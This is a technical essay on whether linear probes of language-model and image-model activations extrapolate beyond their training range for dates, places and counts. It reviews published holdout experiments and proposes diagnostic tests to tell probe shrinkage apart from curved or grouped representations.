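Proximity error is the share of other items that a probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself. If a probe places Lima 900 km from its true position, and places 3% of the other items within 900 km of that position, the proximity error for Lima is 0.03. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Gurnee and Tegmark use this measure because an error of 500 km matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

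A low proximity error is weak evidence that a probe keeps the right scale. Suppose a probe for release dates was fitted on items up to 2009, never predicts a later date, and dates every item from the 2010s to 2009. For an item from 2015, no other prediction is closer to 2015, so the proximity error is zero, the best possible score, even though the probe has saturated completely.

The averages in the table also hide the results for the end blocks, which for historical figures are only two centuries out of about 30. Leaving out a century raised the average error by just 0.004, but if the whole increase came from the two end centuries, the error for each would have risen by about 0.06. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for the first and last decades of the entertainment data and 0.1 for the first and last years of headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark report only the average, so we can't tell how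 much of the increase came from the end blocks.

New York comes closest to testing extrapolation beyond the edge of the map, because leaving out one of its five boroughs usually removes an outer part of the city. With a borough left out, the error is 0.433, which is not much better than chance. But the New York probe was already poor on a random split, so it had little accuracy to carry over to a new borough.

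The probe usually placed a country left out of training in the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark judged direction by the angle between the true and predicted centres, and found the same pattern for US states. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned geographic features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

Shrinkage would also produce a correct angle on a perfectly straight map. If a probe shrinks latitude and longitude toward the training mean by the same factor, it places each country too close to that mean but in the correct direction from it. The angle alone therefore can't show whether the probe's conversion to degrees is wrong or its predictions are compressed.

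Gurnee and Tegmark also cite the gap between rank correlation and R² in probes on a few principal components. Part of that gap is arithmetical, as explained earlier. The first several components mostly separated kinds of item, such as cities from natural landmarks, which explains why a probe needs more than a few of them. All these scores came from a random split, so a high rank correlation does not mean the order would hold beyond the training range.

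In another test, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one kind of item at a time, such as all the books, when training the probe. On the entertainment data, this raised the 70B model's proximity error from 0.159 to 0.271, while the rank correlation stayed high. They suspect the predictions shifted by a constant amount, because songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades. A probe can therefore misdate items of a kind missing from its training data, even if that data covered their years well.

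They suspect that the model uses "a discretized hierarchical mesh", which represents each place as a combination of its nearest reference points at several levels of detail. If so, a probe should do reasonably well on a country left out of its training data, because the country shares its coarser reference points with its neighbours. It should do badly on a missing continent, because few places in the training data would share any reference points with it.

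### The earliest and latest death years

Elan Barenholtz tested the ends of the range separately in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same historical figures. Barenholtz divided the death years into five blocks with about the same number of people in each, left out one block at a time, and fitted a ridge probe on the other four. Leaving out the first or last block is a range holdout, and leaving out any of the middle three is an ordinary block holdout. The probes used activations from layer 19 of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. For comparison, Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe on GloVe vectors averaged over the words in each name.

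The table gives the median absolute error in years. The last column estimates the error of a probe that returns the training mean for everyone. This estimate assumes that deaths are spread evenly within each of the four later blocks and that the earliest block has a mean of about 700, which fits the overall spread of the data.

| Death years left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B | Constant guess |
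|---|---|---|---|---|
| −935 to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 | 700–900 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 | 190 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 | 90 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 | 360 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 | 630 |

On a random split, the median error for Llama-2-7B was 101 years. Leaving a middle block out of training raised this error by at most a third, but leaving out an end block made it three to five times as large.

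Among the middle blocks, the result for 1600–1814 is much stronger evidence that the Llama-2 probe can fill a gap than the result for 1386–1599. The probe was off by 97 years for 1600–1814, where a constant guess would be off by about 360. For 1386–1599, a constant guess would do slightly better than the probe because the block lies close to the training mean.

In the latest block of death years, the probe did worse than if its predictions had levelled off at 1814, the end of its training range. The dataset takes up to 350 people from each decade, so the median death year in that block is about 1918. Levelling off at 1814 would give a median error of about 104 years, but the actual figure was 337. The published errors don't show whether the predictions were too early or too late. If they were too late, they would typically put a death in 1918 at around 2255, so they were more likely too early,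 at around 1580. That is less than halfway from the training mean, roughly 1290, to the true date.

Compression from noise explains only part of this error. If the scale were linear, an R² of 0.78 on the random split would imply noise of about 240 years. With that much noise, a probe fitted on the four earlier blocks would have a slope of about 0.75 and would date a death in 1918 to about 1760. Allowing for scatter, the median error would be around 170 years, half the median error Barenholtz found.

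At the early end, compression explains more of the error. Without the first block, the fit covers only 1151–2021, and the same noise lowers the slope to about 0.52. On a straight scale, the probe would date someone who died in 700 to about 1130, 430 years too late, while the observed median error was 509 years. Thin pretraining coverage may explain some of the remaining error, since far less text exists about people of the first millennium. Thin coverage can't explain the errors after 1815, a period the training text covers in great detail.

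The remaining error at the late end may arise because the probe relied on features that track the date only up to 1814, or because the representation changes direction as the years advance. The medians don't show how the error grows with distance from 1814, which would help to distinguish these causes. The activations also come from one layer in each of two fairly old models.

R² pooled over all five blocks was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with 0.78 and 0.68 on a random split. The two end blocks contributed most of the squared error, judging by the medians.

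### A missing continent

Barenholtz repeated the experiment with places, leaving out one continent at a time. The table gives the median errors in degrees for Llama-2-7B. On a random split, the median errors were about 3 degrees for latitude and 8 for longitude.

| Continent left out | Places | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6 | 152.5 |
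| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4 | 147.8 |

Leaving out the Americas comes close to holding out a whole range of longitudes, because little else in the data lies west of 30°W apart from some Pacific islands such as Samoa. Based on rough central longitudes for the other continents, the mean longitude of the remaining training data is about 58°E. Always guessing that mean would give an error of about 143° for a typical American place at 85°W. The median errors for GloVe, Word2Vec, Pythia and Llama-2 ranged from 142° to 153°, so none of the probes did noticeably better than a constant guess.

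The result for Oceania is similar. Without it, the mean longitude of the remaining places is close to 0°, about 145° from eastern Australia, and the Llama-2 probe was off by 148°. The Pythia probe's median error was 181°. Two points on a globe can't be more than 180° apart in longitude, so the error was evidently calculated on a flat scale. If the Pythia probe's predictions were too far west, it typically placed Australian towns in the Atlantic.

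The words associated with place names may explain this. Barenholtz found that in GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are closer to words connected with American cities and universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Australia and New Zealand probably help make British spelling a sign of the east. Without them in the fit, it would point more strongly toward Britain. The experiment does not show whether the probes on Pythia and Llama-2 use such cues.

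When Oceania is left out, South America and South Africa keep its latitudes in the training data, so the holdout does not test extrapolation to new latitudes. The Llama-2 probe's latitude predictions for Oceania were still off by 54°, and the places it was trained on at those latitudes did not resemble Australia.

Llama-2's R² over all five continents was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much better on single countries, as expected if neighbouring countries share features. Their hierarchical mesh would produce this difference, and so would any other representation in which places resemble only others in the same region.

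### A noisy scale or a set of groups?

Barenholtz argues that the probes mostly sort items into groups, such as centuries and countries. Using only a person's true century, and predicting the average death year for that century, gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Within a century, the death years predicted from Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true ones. On this view, the probe recovers roughly which century someone belongs to but almost nothing about the order of death years within it.

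But a straight scale with a lot of noise would give the same result. Death years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, much less than the noise of about 240 years. The expected correlation within a century is

r = 29 / √(29² + τ²)

where the noise variance τ² follows from R² and the overall spread of death years, about 450 years.

| Representation | R² | Correlation within centuries | Expected on a straight scale |
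|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A second result fits a noisy scale equally well. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the person's true century, R² rose from 0.78 to 0.94. If the scale were straight but noisy, averaging would remove the noise and leave only the compression, giving an R² of about 0.95. So the weak ordering within centuries is not evidence against a timeline. The late-end holdout is better evidence that something other than noise affects the predictions.

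The argument about groups is better supported for places. The same calculation gives an expected within-country correlation of 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, but the Llama-2 probe reached only 0.35 and 0.23. Its accuracy therefore seems to depend partly on country membership.

Barenholtz also subtracted from the activations everything a linear map could predict from an item's country, then fitted new probes to what was left. These probes ordered places within their countries better than the original ones had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. So the weights that best tell countries apart differ from those that best locate a place inside its country. R² for the coordinates themselves fell to almost zero, which was inevitable because only 3% to 4% of the variance lies within countries.

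Some of the random-split accuracy doesn't require a language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg tried to predict the same labels from spelling alone, by counting the sequences of two to four characters in each name. The R² was 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places, 0.33 for New York, 0.60 for historical figures, 0.45 for headlines and 0.16 for entertainment. Some names in the dataset make this easier, such as "Iowa's Dallas County" and the many New York names that contain a borough or a number.

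For New York, the spelling baseline matched the probe on the largest Llama-2 model, whose score of 0.36 lies within the baseline's margin of error, and beat the probe on the smallest, which scored 0.22. For world places, the published probes captured 70% to 77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained. These comparisons use Gurnee and Tegmark's original split, which doesn't hold out whole regions. But spelling cues are local, so a probe can't learn from European town names what Australian ones look like.

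The entertainment score is some evidence that such cues carry over poorly. Its split puts all the works of one author or musician in either the training set or the test set, so a probe cannot use a name it saw in training to date another of that person's works. Garg suggests this may be why the baseline is so low.

Probes with similar scores on a random split can score very differently on unseen periods. Barenholtz fitted probes on Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. On a random split, these vectors predicted death years almost as well as Llama-2-7B, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82 on the same people. When Barenholtz left whole periods out of training, the entity vectors scored −0.27 and Llama-2 scored 0.19. This second pair of scores covers different sets of people, since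 only 63% of the figures have an entity vector, but the gap still suggests that Llama-2 encodes something about time that carries over better to unseen periods.

### The seam in longitude and the limits of latitude

Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific. Fiji, at about 178°E, and Samoa, at about 172°W, are only 10° apart, but their labels differ by 350°. A linear probe on a smooth representation of the Earth would have to give very different outputs for nearly identical activations.

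One way to avoid the jump is to predict a point on a globe. For latitude φ and longitude θ, the three coordinates are

x = cos φ · cos θ, y = cos φ · sin θ, z = sin φ

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted linear probes for these coordinates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. The average distance between true and predicted positions, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles. The test used a random 20% of the places, after jacob_drori had removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 because the model could not name their country. The result therefore applies to places the model knows and regions the probe has seen.

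Switching to a globe removes the seam, but the probe would still have to predict values well beyond its training range. With the Americas held out of training, hardly any place in the training data has a y-coordinate below about −0.5, while Lima's is about −0.95.

Latitude doesn't wrap around as longitude does, but it ends at 90°, and few inhabited places lie beyond 70°N or 55°S. A test of extrapolation in latitude must therefore stop the training range much closer to the equator. Even then, the held-out places differ from the training places in climate, language and wealth as well as latitude, so any of these differences could cause the probe to fail.

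The distribution of land also makes extrapolation harder to test for places than for years. An experimenter can test a probe one year past its training range, then ten, then fifty, but the next large group of places west of Europe and Africa is across the Atlantic. The dataset is also biased toward the English-speaking world because it comes from English Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark mention that Britain has many more railway stations in the data than any other country, which could lead a probe to associate railway stations with British coordinates.

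### Recent years and future dates

The end of a model's training text is a boundary specific to dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tenses a model associates with different years to estimate which year it treats as the present. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. For OLMo-7B, whose data ended in early 2023, the estimate was 2022.

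This test measured the models' outputs rather than probing their activations, but it shows that models associate different grammar with years on either side of the boundary. A year probe might therefore use tense, which would help it separate past from future but not 2040 from 2090. Pretraining data also covers future years less, so a probe's errors on them could come from that drop in coverage rather than from a failure to extrapolate.

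Models may also represent years by their distance from a reference point. *The Other Mind* (2025) gave Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models about 500,000 pairs of years and asked how similar the years in each pair were. It then fitted linear probes to predict several measures of the distance between the two years, including a logarithmic one and one based on a reference year. Because the probes predict distances between years, their scores don't show whether a probe for the year itself would extrapolate.

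A scale of this kind would make a probe date years outside its training range too late. Suppose a representation is linear in the logarithm of the number of years before 2025, and we fit a noise-free probe on 1800–1900. It would date 1700 to about 1742, 1900 to about 1905, 1950 to about 1993 and 2000 to about 2181. The errors at the late end of Barenholtz's experiment are probably in the opposite direction, with years dated too early, so a scale like this is unlikely to explain them.

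Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, used biographies written while their subjects were alive to predict the year each person died. They gave the same biographies to text encoders (models that turn a text into a vector) whose training data ended at different dates. An encoder trained on later text might have learned when the person died, but they found no sign of this on clean historical text. The experiment tests for leaked knowledge, not extrapolation. The same design could separate the effect of the probe's training range from that of pretraining coverage, which is hard to do with a single model.

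*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small neural networks to predict latitude and longitude from language models' activations on descriptions of places in Los Angeles. Errors were lower for models fine-tuned with location information than for untuned ones. Decoding worked at least as well when the tuned models received coordinates as a continuous encoding as when they received them as text. The probes were not linear, and results from one city provide little evidence about positions far outside it.

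## How can one tell a fault of the probe from a property of the representation?

A probe fitted on 1800–1900 can date a 1950 event too early for four reasons. Two are faults of the probe that a better fit would correct. Noise and the ridge penalty may have shrunk its predictions, or the training data may not have fully determined its direction, so that it relies on features that track the date only within the nineteenth century. The other two are properties of the representation. The activations may lie on a curved manifold, or they may hold a separate feature for each decade that marks whether a date falls in it.

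Seven tests help to tell these causes apart. Most need labelled events from outside the probe range, which the researcher keeps out of the original fit.

### 1. Plot predictions against true values

One test is to average the predictions for each decade, then fit one slope inside the probe's training range and another outside it. Shrinkage gives the same low slope in both. The other causes allow a slope near 1 inside the range and a different slope outside it. If the representation is curved, the predictions bend gradually, and if it consists of membership features, the later decades all get the same date. An underdetermined direction can produce almost any pattern.

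The plot can mislead when there are few events. In the earlier example with 20 years of noise, predictions scatter by about 14 years around their average, so with 50 events the slope over a 50-year stretch has a standard error of about 0.13. This is barely small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.7 from one of 0.4. Averages can also hide two clusters, one near the true date and one near the training mean, so plotting individual events as well helps reveal them.

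### 2. Vary λ and the width of the probe range

The shrinkage formula, rearranged, is

1/slope − 1 = (τ² + λ/(n·s²)) / V

where V is the variance of the years in the fit and τ is the noise in years. The left side rises in a straight line with λ and falls in proportion to V. A researcher can therefore measure the slope at several values of λ, extend the line to λ = 0, and multiply by V to get τ². In the earlier example, a slope of 0.68 on 1800–1900 gives τ² = 400. The formula then predicts a slope of 0.89 for a probe fitted on 1700–1900 and 0.34 for one fitted on 1850–1900. If the measured slopes agree, shrinkage is enough to explain them. Real noise differs between directions, which bends the line in λ somewhat, so changing the width is the cleaner check.

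When the training data don't fully determine the probe's direction, changing λ can move the prediction for 1950 a long way while hardly changing the one for 1850. But a stable prediction can still be wrong. In the example of two coordinates that agree only until 1900, every small λ gives the same equal weights and therefore the same wrong date. If the training range is widened to 1910, the coordinates disagree within the training data, so the regression drops the bad one and the error disappears for all later years. When the years lie on a curve or are represented by membership features, widening the range usually just moves the failure to the new edge.

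Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) carried out part of this test in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and fitted probes for nesting depth and the distance between brackets. On strings whose length or depth lay outside the training distribution, the predictions still correlated with the true values, but R² was negative. Changing the probes' regularisation did not alter this pattern, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that overfitting was not the cause. Shrinkage could still explain the pattern, because removing the penalty leaves the noise term τ² in place, and a compressed probe tested beyond its range also preserves the order of the values and gets a negative R².

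### 3. Fit the activations from the labels and invert the fit

This is the classical calibration described earlier, which brings the slope back to 1 on a straight scale.

Inverting the fit does almost nothing to correct the other causes. In the sine example, the inverted fit predicts 1918 for 1950, as the ordinary probe did. With the two coordinates that diverge in 1900, it again gives them equal weight and returns 1925. With independent decade features, it returns the training mean. So if inversion repairs the slope, shrinkage was the main cause. If it doesn't, the researcher must first rule out a poor estimate of the direction, which alone lowers the slope when there are few events.

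The same fit can be used to check for curvature without any outside events, by subtracting the fitted line from the activations and averaging the residuals for each decade. These averages are close to zero if the scale is straight, but if it is curved they bow to one side in the middle of the range and to the other side at the ends. The bow may be small enough for ordinary noise to hide it, as in the sine example, where it never exceeds about 2% of the distance the activation travels between 1800 and 1900.

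### 4. Fit a second linear probe on the full range

If a new probe fitted on 1800–2000 dates twentieth-century events well, and with a slope close to the one inside the original range, the activations contain those dates in a form a linear probe can read. Thin pretraining coverage then cannot explain the original probe's failure.

All four causes would produce this result, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If the representation is a curve, a linear probe can combine enough waves to fit whatever range it is trained on. If the representation consists of membership features, the regression assigns a weight to each new decade. Leaving alternate decades out of the second fit would reveal independent membership features, because predictions for the missing decades would fall back to the mean. Testing the second probe on events after 2000, beyond its training range, would help distinguish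 a direction that the first fit missed from a curve that keeps bending.

### 5. Rescale the predictions with a few outside points

A researcher can fit a line through the probe's predictions for a few events later than the training range, then use that line to correct the predictions for events further out and check the corrected dates. If the probe only shrinks its predictions, one correction factor works at every distance, and the researcher could have estimated it inside the range. If the representation curves, the factor has to grow with distance, and no factor helps once the predictions are flat. If the probe relies on features that mark membership in particular decades, rescaling can't help, because every later decade gets the same prediction.

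An underdetermined direction can pass this test by luck. If half of the prediction comes from a coordinate that stops changing at 1900, the later predictions rise at half the correct rate, and doubling their distance from 1900 corrects them perfectly. The same correction would make the predictions before 1900 wrong, so one has to check it on both sides of the edge of the training range. A few points may also be too few to measure the slope precisely. With 20 years of noise, ten events spread over the twentieth century determine a slope of 0.68 only to within about 0.15.

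### 6. Plant a straight scale in real activations

One can assign each event a random number z between 0 and 200, unrelated to its date, and add s·z·v to its activation, where v is a random direction of length 1, the same for every event. One then runs the whole pipeline on z instead of the year, fitting the probe on events with z below 100 and testing it on those with z above 100. The scale s should be chosen so that the planted numbers get the same R² on a random split as the real years do.

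The planted scale is linear by construction, so any failure to extrapolate on it comes from the fit. If the probe falls as far short on the planted scale as it does on the years, the fit is enough to explain the error on the years. If it extrapolates well on the planted scale but not on the years, shrinkage is not the main cause. Planting the true year instead of a random number tests whether the training data leave the probe's direction underdetermined. A probe that still fails at 1950 has relied on other features even though a linear one was available.

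The result of this test depends heavily on the strength of the planted signal. At the penalty Emneby and colleagues used on Llama-2-7B (λ/n = 1.25), a perfectly straight direction with an activation variance of 0.1 would get a slope of at most 0.1/(0.1 + 1.25), or 0.07. The test is a proposal, and no published study of probes for numbers, years or places appears to have used it.

### 7. Try a curved readout

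If the scale is curved, a readout of the right shape should do better outside the training range than a linear one. In the sine example, x = (2/π)·arcsin(h) recovers 1950 exactly, but it is sensitive to noise where the curve flattens. If h is 0.05 too low, the estimate for 1950 falls to 1930, while the estimate for 1850 moves by only three years. A curved readout would not help on a straight scale, which has no curve to correct, or with membership features, where no readout has fitted weights for the later decades.

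Fitting a curved readout means assuming how the representation continues outside the training range. For example, fitting a wave with a period of 400 years to years up to 1900 assumes that the same wave continues after 1900. A flexible readout might also find a pattern where none exists. Kadlčík and colleagues checked for this by confirming that their probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled number embeddings. However, they did not hold out a range, so the success of their sinusoidal probe does not show that a curved readout extrapolates. If such a probe failed outside its training range, the representation could still follow a curve of another shape.

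### What each cause predicts

| Test | Shrinkage | Underdetermined direction | Curved manifold | Membership features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | Straight line, same low slope throughout | Accurate inside, anything outside | Accurate inside, then a gradual bend | Accurate inside, one repeated value outside |
| Vary λ and width | Slope follows the formula | Wider range can cure the failure | Failure usually moves to the new edge | Failure moves to the last group in the fit |
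| Invert the fit | Slope returns to 1 | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Full-range probe | Straight scale, slope from the formula | Straight scale, also beyond the new edge | Nearly straight, fails beyond the new edge | Right for the groups in the fit only |
| Rescale | One factor works everywhere | May work outside but not inside | Factor grows with distance | No factor works |
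| Plant a scale | Fails as much as the real label | Random label works, true label may not | Works | Works |
| Curved readout | No gain | No reliable gain | Can extrapolate | No gain |

These entries are deduced from a simple model of each cause, and real activations may combine several causes. Published experiments cover the plots, some changes to the penalty, refits on new data and rescaling. Nobody appears to have compared measured slopes with the formula, used an inverted fit to date events outside the range, or tried a curved readout on a range holdout of numbers, years or places.

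### A case of compression: deaths after 1814

The Llama-2-7B probe in *World Properties without World Models* was fitted on deaths up to 1814. Its errors on later deaths were about twice as large as noise would cause on a straight scale. Its slope on those later deaths was probably about 0.46, compared with about 0.75 from noise alone.

A large penalty could lower the slope that far, but by the same formula it would also have cut R² inside the training range from about 0.75 to 0.64. Cross-validation would have rejected it, because Barenholtz chose λ from 29 values by leave-one-out error. Probes fitted on the whole period predict the later dates reasonably well, which also rules out thin coverage. If the features for each century were wholly independent, the error would have matched that of a constant guess, about 630 years.

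The remaining explanations are that the training data don't fully determine the probe's direction, that the representation is curved, or that different centuries share features. The easiest next step would be to plot the results by decade after 1814, followed by a test that plants an artificial scale of matching strength in the representation. All of this is inferred from summary figures.

### A case of saturation: lists longer than ten

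In the second case, Ait Hou and colleagues' list-counting probe predicted about 9.9 for every length beyond its training range of 3 to 10, so no rescaling could correct its predictions.

They also fitted a probe on the full range of 3 to 15, at the last layer they examined. Its average predictions on held-out lists were:

| True number of items | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
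| Average prediction | 11.00 | 11.98 | 13.06 | 13.94 | 14.86 |

The slope over these five lengths is 0.97, compared with almost exactly 1 for lengths 3 to 10. So the activations distinguish 11 items from 15, and a single set of weights predicts every length at nearly the right scale.

This complicates Ait Hou and colleagues' conclusion that no single direction for number can be extended indefinitely. The weights from the full-range fit are a single direction, and they work at least up to 15. The short lists may not have contained enough information to find those weights. Alternatively, the second probe may have fitted a curve or a set of shared features over a longer stretch, in which case it would level off at 15 as the first did at 10. Testing it on lists of 16 to 25 items would distinguish between these explanations, but the lists in the study stop at 15.

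### Why random features also allow a linear readout

Both cases rely on a linear probe working over the full range. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that such success is weak evidence about how a network is organised, because a linear probe can also succeed on a network with random weights.

In an untrained network, each feature is some arbitrary function ψ of the input x. A smooth quantity z can be written as a weighted average over all the features that the network might have drawn:

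z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ_ω(x)]

where ω labels a feature and β(ω) is its weight. A real network holds only d of these features. A probe that uses the weights β(ωᵢ)/d computes the average over that sample, and like any sample average it has a squared error that shrinks as 1/d. Kutluozen and colleagues show that for k quantities

d ≥ k·K²·R² / (ε·δ)

features are enough to bring the total squared error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Here K limits the size of the features, and R is larger for quantities that vary more abruptly with the input. With one quantity, K and R equal to 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this means 1,000 features, fewer than any Llama-2 model has.

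The theorem shows that good weights exist, but not that a regression on part of the range will find them, so it doesn't help with extrapolation.

How far the argument applies at realistic sizes has to be tested. On the drawn scenes, linear probes had an R² of 0.88 on DINOv3 and 0.33 on an untrained copy of the model with 768 features. Much of that gap came from the penalty. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same λ shrank their weights far more. With λ chosen by cross-validation, R² was 0.91 on DINOv3 and 0.66 on the untrained copy.

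### The definition of a linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stricter standard than a good probe score. A network is a linear world model of some quantities if its activations have the form

f(x) = W·z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z̃ holds the quantities after rescaling them to be uncorrelated with variance 1, μ is a constant, and ε is everything else, which must be uncorrelated with z̃. The average squared length of ε may be at most σ² times the variance that W·z̃ contributes. At σ² = 0 the activations are an exact straight-line image of the quantities.

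Almost any network fits this form for some σ², because a least-squares fit always leaves an uncorrelated remainder. The definition is therefore a scale rather than a yes-or-no test, and three diagnostics determine where a network falls on it.

Reverse prediction fits the activations from the labels and measures the share of the activations' variance that the labels explain. This reverse R² equals 1/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the ratio of unexplained to explained variance under the best linear fit. For DINOv3 the reverse R² is 18%, so the rest of the activation has about 4.6 times the variance of the part that is linear in the positions. Because r quantities can explain no more variance than the r largest principal components, Kutluozen and colleagues also report the score as a fraction of that maximum.

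Spectral concentration takes the r largest principal components of the activations, rescales each to variance 1, and averages the fraction of each that is linear in the labels. It measures how closely the main directions of the activations align with the quantities, regardless of how much variance each direction holds.

Out-of-distribution transfer fits an ordinary probe under one condition and tests it under another. What counts as another condition differs between their experiments.

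### What the simulation and the image models showed

In the earlier simulation of points in a square, whose sides run from −1 to 1, the results with 1,024 hidden units were:

| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² on outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 0.996 |
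| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse prediction reveals differences among the three networks that the ordinary probe does not, but it predicts extrapolation poorly. Reverse R² was a fifth lower in one trained network than in the other, but their scores on outer points were nearly the same. The untrained network also kept most of its accuracy on those points.

Training again had a large effect on reverse prediction in the image models. On the drawn scenes, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling, compared with 5% for its untrained copy. Spectral concentration was 0.26 in the trained model and 0.03 in the untrained copy. All six pretrained transformers tested had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies, by 0.145 to 0.235. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, the trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and the untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

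Larger models were not more linear in this sense. From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models tested, ordinary R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A model can also have a high reverse R² without training. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple computer-drawn objects, reverse R² was 0.67 for the untrained DINOv3 and 0.11 for the trained one. It was 0.84 for raw pixels, because on a plain background an object's size and colour account for most of the image.

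### What "out of distribution" means in each experiment

| Experiment | Fit | Test | Values beyond the probe range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Points within 0.8 of the centre | Points further out | For some of the points |
| Drawn scenes | One drawing style | The other style | No |
| Three sets of synthetic images | Half of the combinations of two factors | The other half | No |
| Drawn faces | Part of one quantity's range | The rest of its range | Yes |

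For any given coordinate in the simulation, only about 40% of the outer points lie beyond the training range, and none lies beyond it by more than an eighth of the range's width. For a probe fitted on the years 1800–1900, that would mean testing no later than 1912.

In transfer between drawing styles, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest sign of learned structure, since the gap between the trained and untrained models persisted when the style changed. But an untrained CLIP, another image model, transferred almost as well as the trained one. On the synthetic images, DINOv3 scored within about 0.01 of its random-split result, as one would expect when every value has already appeared in the fit.

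Only the drawn faces provide a range holdout. Probes fitted on part of the range of face radius predicted the remaining radii with an R² of 0.96 for DINOv3 and 0.20 for its untrained copy. This is a rare published success for a linear probe beyond its training range, but the predictions could still be somewhat compressed. If the test radii lay evenly on both sides of the training range, a slope of 0.8 between predicted and true radii would be enough for an R² of 0.96. The probes failed on skin hue in both models, with negative R². Hue is circular, and the predictions for it already bent at both ends on a random split. For skin saturation, the untrained copy did better than the trained model.

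### What should "linearly represented" mean?

A network may have neither a linear world model nor a random tangle of features. It may instead give each year its own point on a smooth curve, in the right order and with no loss of information. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that such an encoding gets a low score on their diagnostics, which are linear. They claim only that a low score rules out a linear world model.

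The objection is right, and high scores can mislead too, because the curves that Karkada and colleagues derived for years can also score high. In the earlier example, similarity falls off exponentially over 100 years and the fit covers 1800–1900. Without noise, the year explains 51% of the variance, which is 97% of the ceiling, and spectral concentration is also 0.97. Yet the probe's predictions turn back toward 1850 after 1900.

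A probe can extrapolate without error from a straight scale that fails the same tests. If one of 100 coordinates equals the year, and the other 99 have the same variance but are unrelated to the year, reverse R² is 0.01. A probe that reads only the year coordinate is still correct for any year, including years outside its training range.

The phrase "linearly represented" covers at least three claims, and different results support different ones: that a linear probe can read the value over some range, that the value lies along one straight direction, and that the value accounts for most of the variation in the activations.

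| Result | Claim it supports | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe works on a random split | The value is readable inside the range | Straight, curved or grouped |
| Linear probe works on a range holdout, slope near 1 | One straight direction, as far as the test went | Whether the value dominates the activations |
| Range holdout fails, inversion restores the slope | Straight direction, with a fault in the fit | How far the direction continues |
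| Range holdout fails, a curved readout works on the same values | Faithful encoding along a curve | Whether the same curve continues further out |
| Reverse R² near 1 | The value dominates the activations inside the range | Whether it continues outside |
| Only a full-range probe works | The outer values are readable | Whether any common scale exists |

The claim about a straight direction is the one that matters for extrapolation, and it should always include the range over which it has been tested. For example, a range holdout can refute the claim that one direction in Llama-2 gives the year with a slope of 1 from 1700 to 2000, but "Llama-2 represents years linearly" is too vague to be right or wrong.

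None of these results shows that the network uses the direction. To test that, researchers change the activations and observe the output. When Ait Hou and colleagues set the probe's reading to the correct count, the model's wrong answers did not improve. Adding the difference between the average activations for the correct count and for the wrong answer corrected up to about a third of the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items in Qwen 2.5-32B. In Gemma 2 27B, a similar edit corrected about 28% of such errors but cut accuracy on lists the model had counted correctly from 100% to 35%. Differences between averages come from fitting activations to labels, as in classical calibration, so the direction that best predicts a count need not be the one that changes the model's answer.
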